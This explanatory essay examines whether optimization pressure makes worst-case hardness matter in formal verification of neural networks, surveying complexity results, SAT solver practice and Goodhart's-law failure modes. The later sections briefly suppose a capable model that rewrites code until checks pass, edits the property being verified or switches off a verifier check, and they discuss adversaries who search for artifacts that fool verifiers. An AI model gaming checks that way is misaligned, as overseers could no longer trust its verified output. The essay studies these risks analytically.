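# Does optimization make the worst case matter in formal verification?

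## What verification asks, and what makes it hard

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. Engineers use it on computer programs, on the circuits inside processors, and more recently on neural networks, which are functions whose numerical weights are set by training. Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a proof covers every input in a chosen range, including those nobody thought to try. Covering every input makes verification hard, and for many kinds of system, researchers know of no algorithm that can always determine in reasonable time whether a property holds. Verification tools still answer many of the questions people give them in practice.

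ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a much-studied example. One version kept its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network reads five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and gives a score to each of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that such testing cannot rule out faulty behaviour in the networks. The networks' inputs vary continuously, so untested encounters lie between any two tested ones.

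A network can fail on a very small part of its input range. A network of three units can output 0 everywhere between 0 and 1 except on an interval two millionths wide, where the output climbs to 1 and drops back. A batch of a thousand random tests misses that interval about 99.8% of the time. Searching deliberately for failures works better than random testing, but an unsuccessful search still does not prove that no failure exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that defences against adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies) often looked successful until someone devised a new kind of attack. They applied their own method to a classifier of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method found a misclassified variant for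 4.38% of the test images and proved that the remaining images had none.

The *artifact* is the thing being examined, such as a program, a circuit or a trained network. A *property* is the statement to prove about it, usually a statement about all its inputs. For ACAS Xu, one property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead within a certain range. An artifact and a property together make an *instance*. A *verifier* takes an instance and tries to prove or refute the property, and the *solver* is the part of the verifier that does the search. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts an artifact that lacks the property. Accepting one is a *false acceptance*. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it reaches a definite answer on every instance, while an incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown". Tjeng and colleagues observe that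 a time limit makes any complete verifier incomplete. A *certificate* is extra data, such as a written-out proof, that lets a simple checker confirm the property quickly.

### A network with two units

Most of the work on verifying neural networks concerns units of one type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It computes relu(z) = max(0, z): a positive number passes through unchanged (the unit is "on") and a negative number becomes 0 (the unit is "off"). Take the network

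f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x)

and the property that f(x) stays at or below 1 for every x between −1 and 1. A person sees at once that f(x) is the absolute value of x and that the property holds. A verifier has to derive this from the weights.

The fastest method bounds each unit separately. On this range relu(x) is at most 1, and so is relu(−x), so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, so a sound verifier that stops here has to return "unknown". The bound is loose because the method treats the two units as independent, but the sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once.

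Splitting the range at x = 0 removes the slack because, on each side of 0, both units have a fixed state and the network is linear.

| relu(x) | relu(−x) | Where this happens | Value of f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | off | x from 0 to 1 | x, at most 1 |
| off | on | x from −1 to 0 | −x, at most 1 |
| on | on | only at x = 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only at x = 0 | 0 |

The two rows that cover more than one point together form a certificate that proves the property, and anyone can check it in a few seconds.

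This example can also be handled without splitting. Tjeng and colleagues encode each ReLU with a variable that must be 0 or 1. Letting the variable also take values in between gives the bounds relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2, which add up to exactly 1. This *relaxation* accounts for both units having the same input x. But it is not always enough. For the network relu(x) − relu(x), which is 0 everywhere, it can show only that the output is at most 1/2, while a split at 0 gives the right answer immediately.

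The verifier needs to split a unit only if the unit is *unstable*, meaning the verifier cannot show that it is always on or always off over the inputs considered. Each unstable unit has two possible states, so k of them have up to 2^k combinations. Fixing one combination leaves a linear problem that standard methods solve quickly, so the difficulty comes from the number of combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which would have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations if all of them were unstable.

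The actual work can be far less than this upper limit. Many combinations never occur. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses the geometric fact that m units in one layer, reading d inputs, cut the input space into at most roughly m^d regions. With a single input, 300 such units make at most 301 intervals. One split can also settle other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs determined the states of all the rest. Even when all the combinations occur, the problem may divide into easy subproblems. A network that adds up the absolute values of 100 separate inputs has 2^100 regions, but a verifier can bound each absolute value separately, using two cases for each, and add the results. An instance becomes hard when it has many cases and no small group of units can be handled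 separately.

### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory measures how hard a problem is by how the work of solving it grows with the size of the instance. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. coNP contains those in which every "no" has such a certificate. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers expect that none exists, which is the conjecture that P and NP differ.

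The complexity class of verification depends on how the question is worded. "Does some input violate the property?" is in NP, since a violating input is itself the certificate. Katz and colleagues gave a proof that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in that proof. The original proof assumed that if a counterexample exists, one can be written down with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off state of every unit as the certificate. A linear program then finds the input, and a standard result about linear programs supplies the missing limit on digits. The original proof also relied on a small sub-network that was supposed to force inputs close to 0 or 1 but allowed every value in between.

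The replacement is the two-unit network from above, shifted sideways to give relu(1/2 − x) + relu(x − 1/2). Between 0 and 1, its output reaches 1/2 only at the two ends, so requiring an output of 1/2 makes a continuous input behave like a true-or-false variable. Sälzer and Lange use this piece to translate 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Each of the n variables becomes an input between 0 and 1 with its own shifted two-unit network. Each clause becomes a ReLU whose output is a penalty. The penalty for "A or B or not C" is relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 when A and B are false and C is true, and 0 for the seven other assignments. The network adds up the two-unit outputs and subtracts the penalties.

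The network's output cannot exceed n/2, and it equals n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Proving that the output stays below n/2 therefore means proving that the clauses have no solution. The construction needs only one hidden layer and one output. The cases are entangled in the sense above because the same variables appear in many clauses.

A verifier usually has to answer the opposite question, "Does every input satisfy the property?", which is coNP-complete. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), widely used complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN answer this question when they certify a network. A counterexample is always a short proof that the property fails. When the property holds, the complete list of cases proves it, but that list may be exponentially long. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists also expect, then for any fixed proof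 format, some networks will have the property but no short proof of it. In that case, a producer who offers to supply a proof with the artifact cannot always supply a short one.

Later results show that the problem stays hard under several restrictions. Froese and colleagues show that the hardness persists with two layers and one output for any range of inputs that contains some solid region, so it does not depend on an oddly shaped range. Sälzer and Lange show that it persists when weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. The limit of m^d regions does not make the problem easy once a network has many layers. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove NP-completeness for networks with a single input and four units per layer. Their construction applies one small piecewise-linear map repeatedly to single out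 2^n tiny neighbourhoods of the input line, one for each assignment of n variables. The problem is in P for networks with one unit per layer and, by the result of Sälzer and Lange, for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

All of this assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers work with finite precision. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showed verification to be PSPACE-complete for networks evaluated in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic of finite width, when the property is a statement about individual bits. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, contains both NP and coNP and is probably larger than either.

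In practice, these theorems force a choice between complete and incomplete verifiers, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes this choice as standard. Complete verifiers split cases and take exponential time in the worst case, while incomplete verifiers use a polynomial-time relaxation and leave some instances undecided.

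*Worst-case hardness* means that no efficient algorithm handles every instance of a problem. The theorems establish this for ReLU verification, assuming that P and NP differ, but they don't show how common the hard instances are. The networks in the proofs are untrained and built to encode logic puzzles, so we have to measure how long verification takes on trained networks.

### Three ways to fail

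Running out of time is only one way verification can go wrong. In the ACAS Xu study, Katz and colleagues proved their first property on 41 of the 45 networks and hit the time limit on the other four. A timeout is frustrating but not misleading, because everyone knows the question is still open.

A verifier can also accept an artifact that lacks the property. Katz and colleagues proved that their mathematical procedure is sound, but their program used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error passed one millionth. They say that such precautions raise confidence in the results but don't guarantee soundness.

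A proof can also be correct when the property it proves is the wrong one. The second ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst of the five scores when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations on 35 networks, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. That property was too strict, but one that is too weak is more dangerous because the verifier then reports success. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, explains why it is hard to write the right property. To state that an image classifier is correct, one would have to define mathematically which pictures show a dog and which a cat, and anyone able to do that would hardly need the network. People therefore verify substitutes. Bollig's formula for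 robustness requires that small changes to an image leave the label unchanged, and a network that labels every image "cat" satisfies it. His formula for fairness requires that a lending decision not depend on sensitive features such as gender, and a network that refuses every applicant satisfies it too.

Worst-case hardness directly affects only the running time. A sound verifier that meets a hard instance keeps searching or gives up, but it doesn't accept a bad artifact. A badly chosen property may be very easy to prove, as the network that always answers "cat" illustrates. Hardness can still lead to false acceptances indirectly, because when instances are slow, people are tempted to take unsound shortcuts such as floating-point arithmetic.

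How likely each of the three failures is might depend on where the artifact came from. *Optimization pressure* is the use of a score to select an artifact from many candidates, and it is stronger the further the selection departs from an ordinary draw. Training a network applies this pressure by repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve a score. So does a program that searches millions of circuits for the smallest, or a capable model that rewrites its code until the checks pass. When strong optimization has produced the artifact, can people still rely on the success their verifiers have had so far, or does the optimization make them likely to meet an artifact that takes too long to check or that a verifier wrongly accepts?

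## The view that typical behaviour is enough

Many engineers would say that anyone with a working verifier need not worry about worst-case theorems. Their best evidence comes from SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, in which clauses can have any length. SAT is also NP-complete, yet chip designers rely on programs that solve it, because questions such as whether two circuits always give the same output translate directly into formulas.

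Malik and Zhang (2009) make the practitioners' case in *Boolean Satisfiability from Theoretical Hardness to Practical Success*, where they say that formulas with a million variables are within reach of modern solvers. Such a formula has 2^1,000,000 possible assignments, and a solver can visit only about a billion points of the search tree in a day, so it has to rule out almost all of the tree without visiting it. It does this by inferring what each guess implies. For example, a formula might consist of the four clauses "not A or not B", "not A or B or not C", "not A or C or not D" and "A or D". If the solver guesses that A is true, the first clause forces B to be false, the second then forces C to be false, and the third forces D to be false. All four clauses then hold, so one guess is enough to solve a formula with 16 possible assignments. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver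 works out which choices caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

These techniques do not work on every formula. Malik and Zhang stress that exponential running time is a worst-case figure, and they credit the solvers' success to the "non-adversarial nature" of practical instances. Lipton's *SAT Solvers* (2009) reports a stronger claim from a workshop on design automation. Ed Clarke, a Turing Award winner who had worked on hardware verification for about three decades, and others held that solvers easily handle all SAT instances that arise naturally.

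This does not contradict the theorems, because the instances that defeat efficient algorithms may be ones nobody needs to solve. Lipton imagines someone who receives a series of graphs (sets of points joined by lines) and always manages to colour the points with four colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The task is NP-hard in general, but every graph in the series happens to be planar, meaning it can be drawn without crossing lines, and planar graphs are easy to colour this way. The person has never heard of planar graphs and so cannot explain the success.

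### Nobody has to verify an arbitrary program

The theory looks even worse for programs in general than for ReLU networks. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "it multiplies its two inputs correctly". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property, however long the algorithm runs. Some people have concluded that nobody could ever verify that an AI is safe.

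The standard reply in the AI safety literature comes from Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argues that even though no method can tell whether an arbitrary system multiplies, engineers can build chips that multiply reliably by deliberately using designs they can understand. Civil engineers likewise don't have to predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry 30-ton vehicles. They need only one bridge that they can show will carry them, and a safety margin lets them show "at least 30 tons" without working out the exact limit.

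*Design Implement and Verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with addition. Suppose a program takes two numbers a and b, runs another program T for a steps, and then returns a + b if T is still running but a + b − 1 if T has stopped. It adds correctly only if T never stops, and no general method can determine whether a program ever stops. Someone building a calculator doesn't need to know whether T stops, because they can write a much simpler program that adds.

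The reply to Rice's theorem also applies to NP-hardness, since a designer can change a circuit that the solver can't handle. Lipton credits Suresh Venkatasubramanian with the idea that this may explain the solvers' success. A hardware designer at Intel may keep refining a design until the solver succeeds, so that designs nobody can check are discarded. A commenter on Lipton's post suggests why such refinement would work. Programmers usually have a simple reason for believing their program is correct, and since people cannot keep track of a hundred cases at once, that reason involves only a few cases, which a solver can find too.

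This conclusively answers anyone who infers from Rice's theorem that verification is impossible, but it assumes a designer who understands the artifact. Yudkowsky himself goes on to warn of an AI built by accumulating working algorithms, whose makers have no deep understanding of how the whole works. *Search versus design*, an essay on trust in artifacts, argues that a designed aircraft comes in layers, with a description of each subsystem that a regulator can examine separately, while an artifact found by search has no such layers.

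A trained network is an artifact of the second kind. Its makers choose the architecture, the data and the score, but not the individual weights. They can still discard a network that the verifier fails to handle and train another, which is a weaker form of the designer's freedom. This works if some candidates are checkable, but it protects only against timeouts, because the makers get no sign when the verifier wrongly accepts a network.

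### How rarely can a solver fail?

Someone who cannot choose the artifact might still hope that hard instances are too rare to encounter. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) collects the known limits on that hope. If a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem failed on only a small number of inputs of each length, this would have drastic consequences.

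| Failures among inputs of length n | What would follow |
| --- | --- |
| At most a fixed power of n | P = NP |
| At most quasi-polynomial, for example n^(log n) | Every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm |
| At most 2^(n^ε) for every ε above 0, once n is large | The polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes built on NP, collapses |

Most theorists believe none of these consequences hold, so they expect every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem to fail more often than this. The limits also cover algorithms that may answer "don't know", counting each such answer as a failure, so they apply to a sound verifier with a polynomial time limit.

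These limits are weaker in practice than they look, because they restrict the number of failures and not their share. Hemaspaandra and Williams show this with padding, which attaches a long tail of 1s to each instance of an NP-complete problem, so that an instance of 100 symbols becomes a string of 10,102 symbols. The padded problem is still NP-complete. Yet a program that answers "no" to every string of that length errs on at most 2^100 of the 2^10,102 strings, a share of one in 2^10,002, because almost no string ends in the required tail. The program is still useless, since it may be wrong on every instance anybody cares about. A low failure rate over all possible inputs is therefore almost no guide to how a program will do on the inputs that actually arrive.

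### Do small random changes remove the hardness?

Another hope is that hard instances are isolated points, so that a small change to one makes it easy. Linear programming gives this some support. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, takes exponential time on certain contrived instances but is fast in practice. Spielman and Teng explained this with *smoothed analysis*, in which an adversary picks the instance, random noise slightly shifts every number in it, and one averages the running time over the noise. With the noise added, even the contrived instances are fast to solve on average. Small changes to the weights might also make hard networks easy to verify, since a construction like that of Sälzer and Lange relies on weights that fit together exactly, which training is unlikely to produce.

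*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) finds that this hope fails in general. An adversary chooses a ReLU network with weights and biases between −1 and 1, and each then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048. Unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy versions of every such network. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

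The proof needs a hard problem with a gap between its two cases. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish 3-SAT formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian turns a formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause, whose highest output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. The highest output is therefore m/3 for formulas of the first kind and at most 3m/10 for the second. The verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed 19m/60, which is halfway between these values, so the highest output is at least m/60 from the threshold in both cases.

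The noise shifts up to 14m + 4 weights and biases. Soltanalian's bounds on how much each of them matters imply that together these shifts move the output by at most about m/110 on average, which is less than the margin. This bound and the margin both grow in proportion to m, so the average shift stays below the margin as the network gets larger, and the chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore solve the original formula problem.

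The size of the gap is crucial. In a numerical check, Soltanalian compared networks whose defects were spread over all their parts with networks that had a single defect. As the number of parts grew from 1 to 128, the noise that the first kind could tolerate stayed near 0.0011, while the noise that the second kind could tolerate fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085. Hardness that depends on a single exact coincidence is therefore as fragile as people who hold this view hope, but some hard networks are surrounded by other hard networks.

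The theorem still starts from a network that an adversary chose. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict a verifier's running time on trained networks, and that it does not rule out fast algorithms where few units are unstable or where training creates helpful margins. It also covers only random changes. A designer who deliberately looks for a checkable design close to the first one, as Venkatasubramanian imagined, may succeed where random changes fail. The work is a technical report, and Soltanalian discloses substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. An independent check would therefore be welcome, although the argument rests on standard results.

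### Where the instances come from

If hard instances are neither extremely few nor isolated, the solvers' success must come from the particular instances that people give them. The record on SAT supports this. According to Hemaspaandra and Williams, modern solvers need exponential time on random formulas of a standard kind but handle a huge variety of industrial ones. Industrial formulas are a small and highly structured subset of all formulas, so "typical" in this view cannot mean "drawn at random from all formulas".

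Part of the structure is known as a *backdoor*, a set of variables whose values, once fixed, let a fast procedure settle the rest of the formula without guessing. A formula with a million variables and a backdoor of 20 variables needs at most 2^20, or about a million, rounds of that procedure. Researchers have found very small backdoors in many industrial formulas, and the ReLU splits that settled most other units in the ACAS Xu networks look like a similar effect. It is less clear why backdoors exist. Hemaspaandra and Williams suggest that they may come from the way people design complex systems, in which case a full explanation would have to draw on social science. Regular structure alone is not enough to make a formula easy to solve. Lipton points out that circuits for the AES encryption standard are very regular, yet solvers are not known to break AES.

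Fortnow (2024), in *Rethinking Heuristica*, also observes that people now solve many of the NP problems that come up in practice, while cryptography, which needs problems that are hard on average, remains secure. SAT researchers he talked with at the Simons Institute suggested that the hard problems are the ones somebody designed to be hard. Fortnow takes the suggestion seriously but knows of no mathematics that captures it. Heuristica, the existing theory's name for a world in which NP problems are easy on average, is a different condition. He lists some possible starting points but says he doesn't yet know the right questions.

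The researchers' remark narrows the view that typical behaviour is enough to a claim about where instances come from, since the formula itself may not reveal whether somebody designed it to be hard. The claim is that engineers who want their designs checked, or at least do not want to prevent it, produce instances that solvers can handle. A commenter under Fortnow's post describes a collaboration in which people who encode problems avoid the patterns that solvers handle badly, and solver programmers ignore those patterns because they never come up. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, holds instead that the worst case is the one to study in AI safety, as in cryptography. Cryptographers have an opponent who looks for the worst case, and the dispute is over whether the makers of an optimized artifact have anything comparable.

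Even on problems from cooperative sources, solvers are less reliable than Clarke's claim suggests. Paul Beame, a complexity theorist who advised Lipton on his post, says that solvers sometimes fail and that no one understands why. He also reports that people doing verification commonly find that correct systems are usually easy to verify and buggy ones cause the trouble. Another comment under Fortnow's post says that solvers often fail in practice and that people tend not to publish the failures.

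Hemaspaandra and Williams end by suggesting that small backdoors, which make a system easy to verify, may also be a sign of inefficient design. If all the software that people verify has such extreme structure, theory would predict a wide range of more efficient programs that nobody has written. A search that rewards efficiency would favour them, and the solvers' record on human designs provides no evidence about how hard those programs would be to verify.

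## The view that optimization undoes typical behaviour

Hemaspaandra and Williams suspect that easy-to-verify designs may be inefficient ones. That is one case of a broader worry, that strongly optimized artifacts differ from the ones on which people have tried their solvers. Various people have defended parts of the argument behind this worry, though no single author defends all of it. It has four premises:

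1. People measured the success of verifiers on artifacts from particular sources, mainly designers who wanted their work checked.
2. Strong optimization is a different source, because it keeps the artifact with the best score and discards the rest.
3. Artifacts that were rare in the old source can become common in the new one if they score well.
4. Artifacts that are slow to check, or that a verifier wrongly accepts, do score well.

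The conclusion is that past success rates no longer apply and that failures will become more common.

The first premise matters because success rates depend heavily on where instances come from. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) repeats an old example about the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. If the distances are random numbers from a fixed range, and the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A, the instances become easy as the number of cities grows. Good results on such instances are weak evidence about other kinds. The second premise is nearly true by definition. But together the two premises show only that researchers have to measure a verifier's performance again on optimized artifacts. The new results could be better than the old ones.

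To illustrate the third premise, suppose that one ordinary artifact in a million would take a verifier a year to check. Someone who draws a single artifact will almost certainly not get a slow one. If slow artifacts always score highest, someone who draws a million and keeps the top scorer will get a slow one about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that the million include at least one. If the score is unrelated to checking time, the chance stays at one in a million. If slow artifacts always score lowest, it is practically zero.

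Picking the best of N independent candidates can make any kind of artifact at most N times as likely as in a single draw. A search through a million candidates will therefore almost never turn up a defect that affects one artifact in a trillion. Training doesn't have this limit, because it changes one network step by step to improve the score instead of drawing candidates independently. It can reach networks that no feasible number of random draws would include.

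Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Several kinds of evidence bear on the third and fourth:

| Evidence | Premise it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Theorems on how much work it takes to produce a hard instance | 3: whether a search with limited computing power can find hard artifacts |
| Experiments that search for instances on which a solver is slow | 3: how far a search gets when slow instances score well by design |
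| Results on whether simple artifacts are easy to check | 4: whether a score that rewards simplicity also keeps verification cheap |
| Verification times of networks trained in different ways | 4: whether slow artifacts score well when the score measures something else |
| Cases in which a bad artifact passed | 4: whether wrongly accepted artifacts score well |

### What the search is aimed at

A search can directly target long verification times. Fravel and his co-authors gave a general-purpose optimizer a solver's running time as the score, and it found harder instances than any in an equally large random sample. Researchers do this to test solvers, and an attacker might do it to stall a review. In such searches, the fourth premise holds by construction for slow artifacts.

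More often the score measures only performance, such as a network's accuracy or a circuit's size, and not ease of verification. Verification may still become harder as a side effect, or it may become easier, for instance if the changes that make a network accurate also leave fewer of its units unstable. Nobody can tell which will happen from the strength of the search, so researchers have to time verifiers on the artifacts that such searches produce.

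A search can also aim to pass the verifier, as when a capable model rewrites a program until the checks pass. Venkatasubramanian imagined a hardware designer who does this by refining a circuit until the solver succeeds. Such a search is harmless if the verifier is sound and the property is the right one. It even makes verification easier, because a verifier with a time limit accepts only artifacts that it can check within the limit.

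The danger comes from errors in the verifier or gaps in the property. Suppose that one candidate in a million does what people want, while one in a thousand is flawed but satisfies the written property because the property omits something. A search that stops at the first approved candidate will return one of the flawed candidates about 999 times out of 1,000. A harder task worsens these odds if good candidates become rarer and the gap stays the same. A longer time limit doesn't help, since the verifier can already check the candidates that exploit the gap.

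### Verification against an adversary

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has made the best-known argument that verification depends on who chooses the case. In a short online post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that many people believe checking a solution is generally easier than finding one because they are thinking of NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

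Several commenters object, much as Yudkowsky did to the use of Rice's theorem, that a reviewer has to judge only the program at hand. They add that the reviewer can send it back if it is too hard to follow. One commenter compares this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

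In the comments, Wentworth replies that verification is likely to be the harder task when there is "some (possibly implicit) adversary", because the verifier must then work on any input that might arrive. Sending work back is a weak defence against an adversary who looks for cases that fool the reviewer, since a fooled reviewer sees no reason to send anything back.

An implicit adversary need not intend harm. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post about his disagreement with fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Wentworth says he expects that close research on almost any product in his house would reveal flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers gain nothing by fixing them. Wentworth thinks Christiano regards such cases as exceptions, because Christiano believes verification is generally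 easy. A commenter on the post reports the opposite, that research into popular products mostly turns up merits they hadn't known about.

The sharpest reply to the halting example is that it matters only if some particular halting program is easier to write than to verify. Another commenter gives an example of this kind from cryptography. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input into a string from which nobody knows how to recover the input. Someone picks a large prime, applies the function and publishes the result. Producing the string takes little work, but a verifier who sees only the string has no practical way to confirm that it came from a prime. However, the verifier's difficulty is a lack of information, which the producer could supply by revealing the prime.

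According to the same discussion, randomness matters here because it increases the number of runs a verifier may have to try. If a simple procedure generates the artifacts without random choices, a verifier who knows the procedure can run it and see whether the same artifact comes out. If the procedure uses N random bits, there are 2^N possible runs.

Another reply draws on computer security, where it is very hard to tell whether software has a hole but usually easy to confirm one that someone has pointed out. People could therefore use AI systems to find holes in the work of other AI systems. The commenter had looked at entries from the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it. Wentworth answers that people would mostly fail to notice harder examples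 even if they were common. The commenter responds that one can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. A further comment was that repeatedly finding and fixing holes doesn't by itself show that none are left. Formal verification has the same asymmetry between refuting a property and proving it.

With a formal verifier, sending work back protects only against timeouts, as does discarding a network and training another. A commenter on Wentworth's later post draws a similar distinction for human reviewers, who can reject work they are unsure of but are at risk from work they are wrongly sure of. A sound verifier removes part of that risk because it never certifies a property that doesn't hold, but the property chosen may still be the wrong one. Wentworth says that stating in a formal language what he wants from outsourced code would take at least as much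 work as writing the code.

His argument applies directly to a producer who wants to get something past the verifier. An ordinary training score doesn't reward defeating a verifier, so it's less clear that training counts as even an implicit adversary. It would count as one if high-scoring networks happened to be hard to check or easy to accept wrongly, which is the fourth premise.

### How measures fail under selection

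People have studied this kind of coincidence as Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who wants a high value of some goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and so keeps only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold. In verification, M might be the number of checks an artifact passes and G how well it does what people want. The paper distinguishes four ways in which such selection goes wrong.

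In *regressional* failure, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. If goal and noise are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, a case with a proxy of 4 has an expected goal value of 2. Selecting for a higher proxy still raises the expected goal value, but by less than the proxy rises. Regressional failure is therefore a reason to discount high scores, but it doesn't imply that more optimization makes things worse.

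*Extremal* failure is more serious. A relationship that held among ordinary cases may not hold among extreme ones, either because people fitted too simple a model to ordinary data or because different rules apply at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Similarly, engineers might learn that networks of a certain size take a minute to verify, then find that this isn't true of networks that score far above any they have timed. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, calls this form especially scary because behaviour changes sharply, often with little or no warning.

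*Causal* failure occurs when somebody acts on the proxy directly. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without teaching students anything. A model that edits the property being verified, or switches off one of the verifier's checks, would be acting on the proxy in the same way.

In *adversarial* failure, another agent exploits the regulator's selection. In Manheim and Garrabrant's small model of this, the regulator's proxy is its goal plus a noise term X, and the agent selects for its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero and is independent of the agent's goal, the product is uncorrelated with that goal across all cases. But the regulator keeps cases with a high proxy, which tend to have a high X, and among those cases the product is positively correlated with the agent's goal. The regulator's selection therefore helps the agent, and examining ordinary cases beforehand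 would not have revealed the correlation.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of this scheme, describes two doubts its author had about the adversarial category, that it is too broad and that its definition refers to agents while the regressional and extremal ones are statistical. The author has since more or less made peace with the second point, but the distinction between agents and statistics helps to clarify Wentworth's phrase "implicit adversary". If a network comes from ordinary training and nobody involved wants the verifier to fail, the adversarial model doesn't apply. Any reason to expect trouble must then come mainly from extremal failure, or from an existing correlation between score and difficulty among ordinary networks.

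### The best of a million candidates

A simple model shows how much such a correlation matters. Suppose that the scores of ordinary artifacts and the base-10 logarithms of their verification times are jointly normal with correlation r. Suppose also that the log times have a standard deviation of 1, so that one standard deviation means a factor of ten in time. An artifact whose score is s standard deviations above the mean then has an expected log time r × s above the average log time.

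The best of a million independent candidates scores on average about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and log verification time is 0.5, the best candidate's expected log time is 0.5 × 4.86 = 2.43 above the mean. Since 10^2.43 is about 270, verifying it typically takes about 270 times as long. With a correlation of −0.5, verification is typically about 270 times faster, and with a correlation of 0, the typical time stays the same.

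For example, if verification typically takes one minute for an ordinary artifact and the verifier gives up after an hour, the verifier fails on 3.8% of ordinary artifacts.

| Correlation between score and log time | Typical time for the best of a million | Chance of exceeding one hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.2 seconds | less than one in a million |
| 0 | 1 minute | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 3 minutes | 10% |
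| 0.5 | 4.5 hours | 77% |

A 96% success rate on ordinary artifacts is therefore compatible with either almost certain success on optimized ones or failure on most of them. Even a correlation of 0.1, which a researcher could easily miss in a small sample, more than doubles the failure rate.

Stronger optimization enlarges the effect without changing its direction. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of a thousand candidates is typically about 42 times slower to verify than an ordinary one, and the best of a billion about 1,100 times slower. At −0.5, the best candidates are faster to verify by the same factors. Whether more optimization makes verification harder or easier depends on the sign of the correlation, so the strength of optimization alone cannot settle the dispute.

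In a search for slow instances, the correlation is 1 because the score is the running time itself, and the best of a million is then typically more than 70,000 times slower. A search for approval under a time limit pushes the running time down. In a search for performance, the sign of the correlation has to be measured. The model covers only running time, but a similar question for false acceptances is whether artifacts that exploit an error score better or worse than the rest.

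### Where the normal model breaks down

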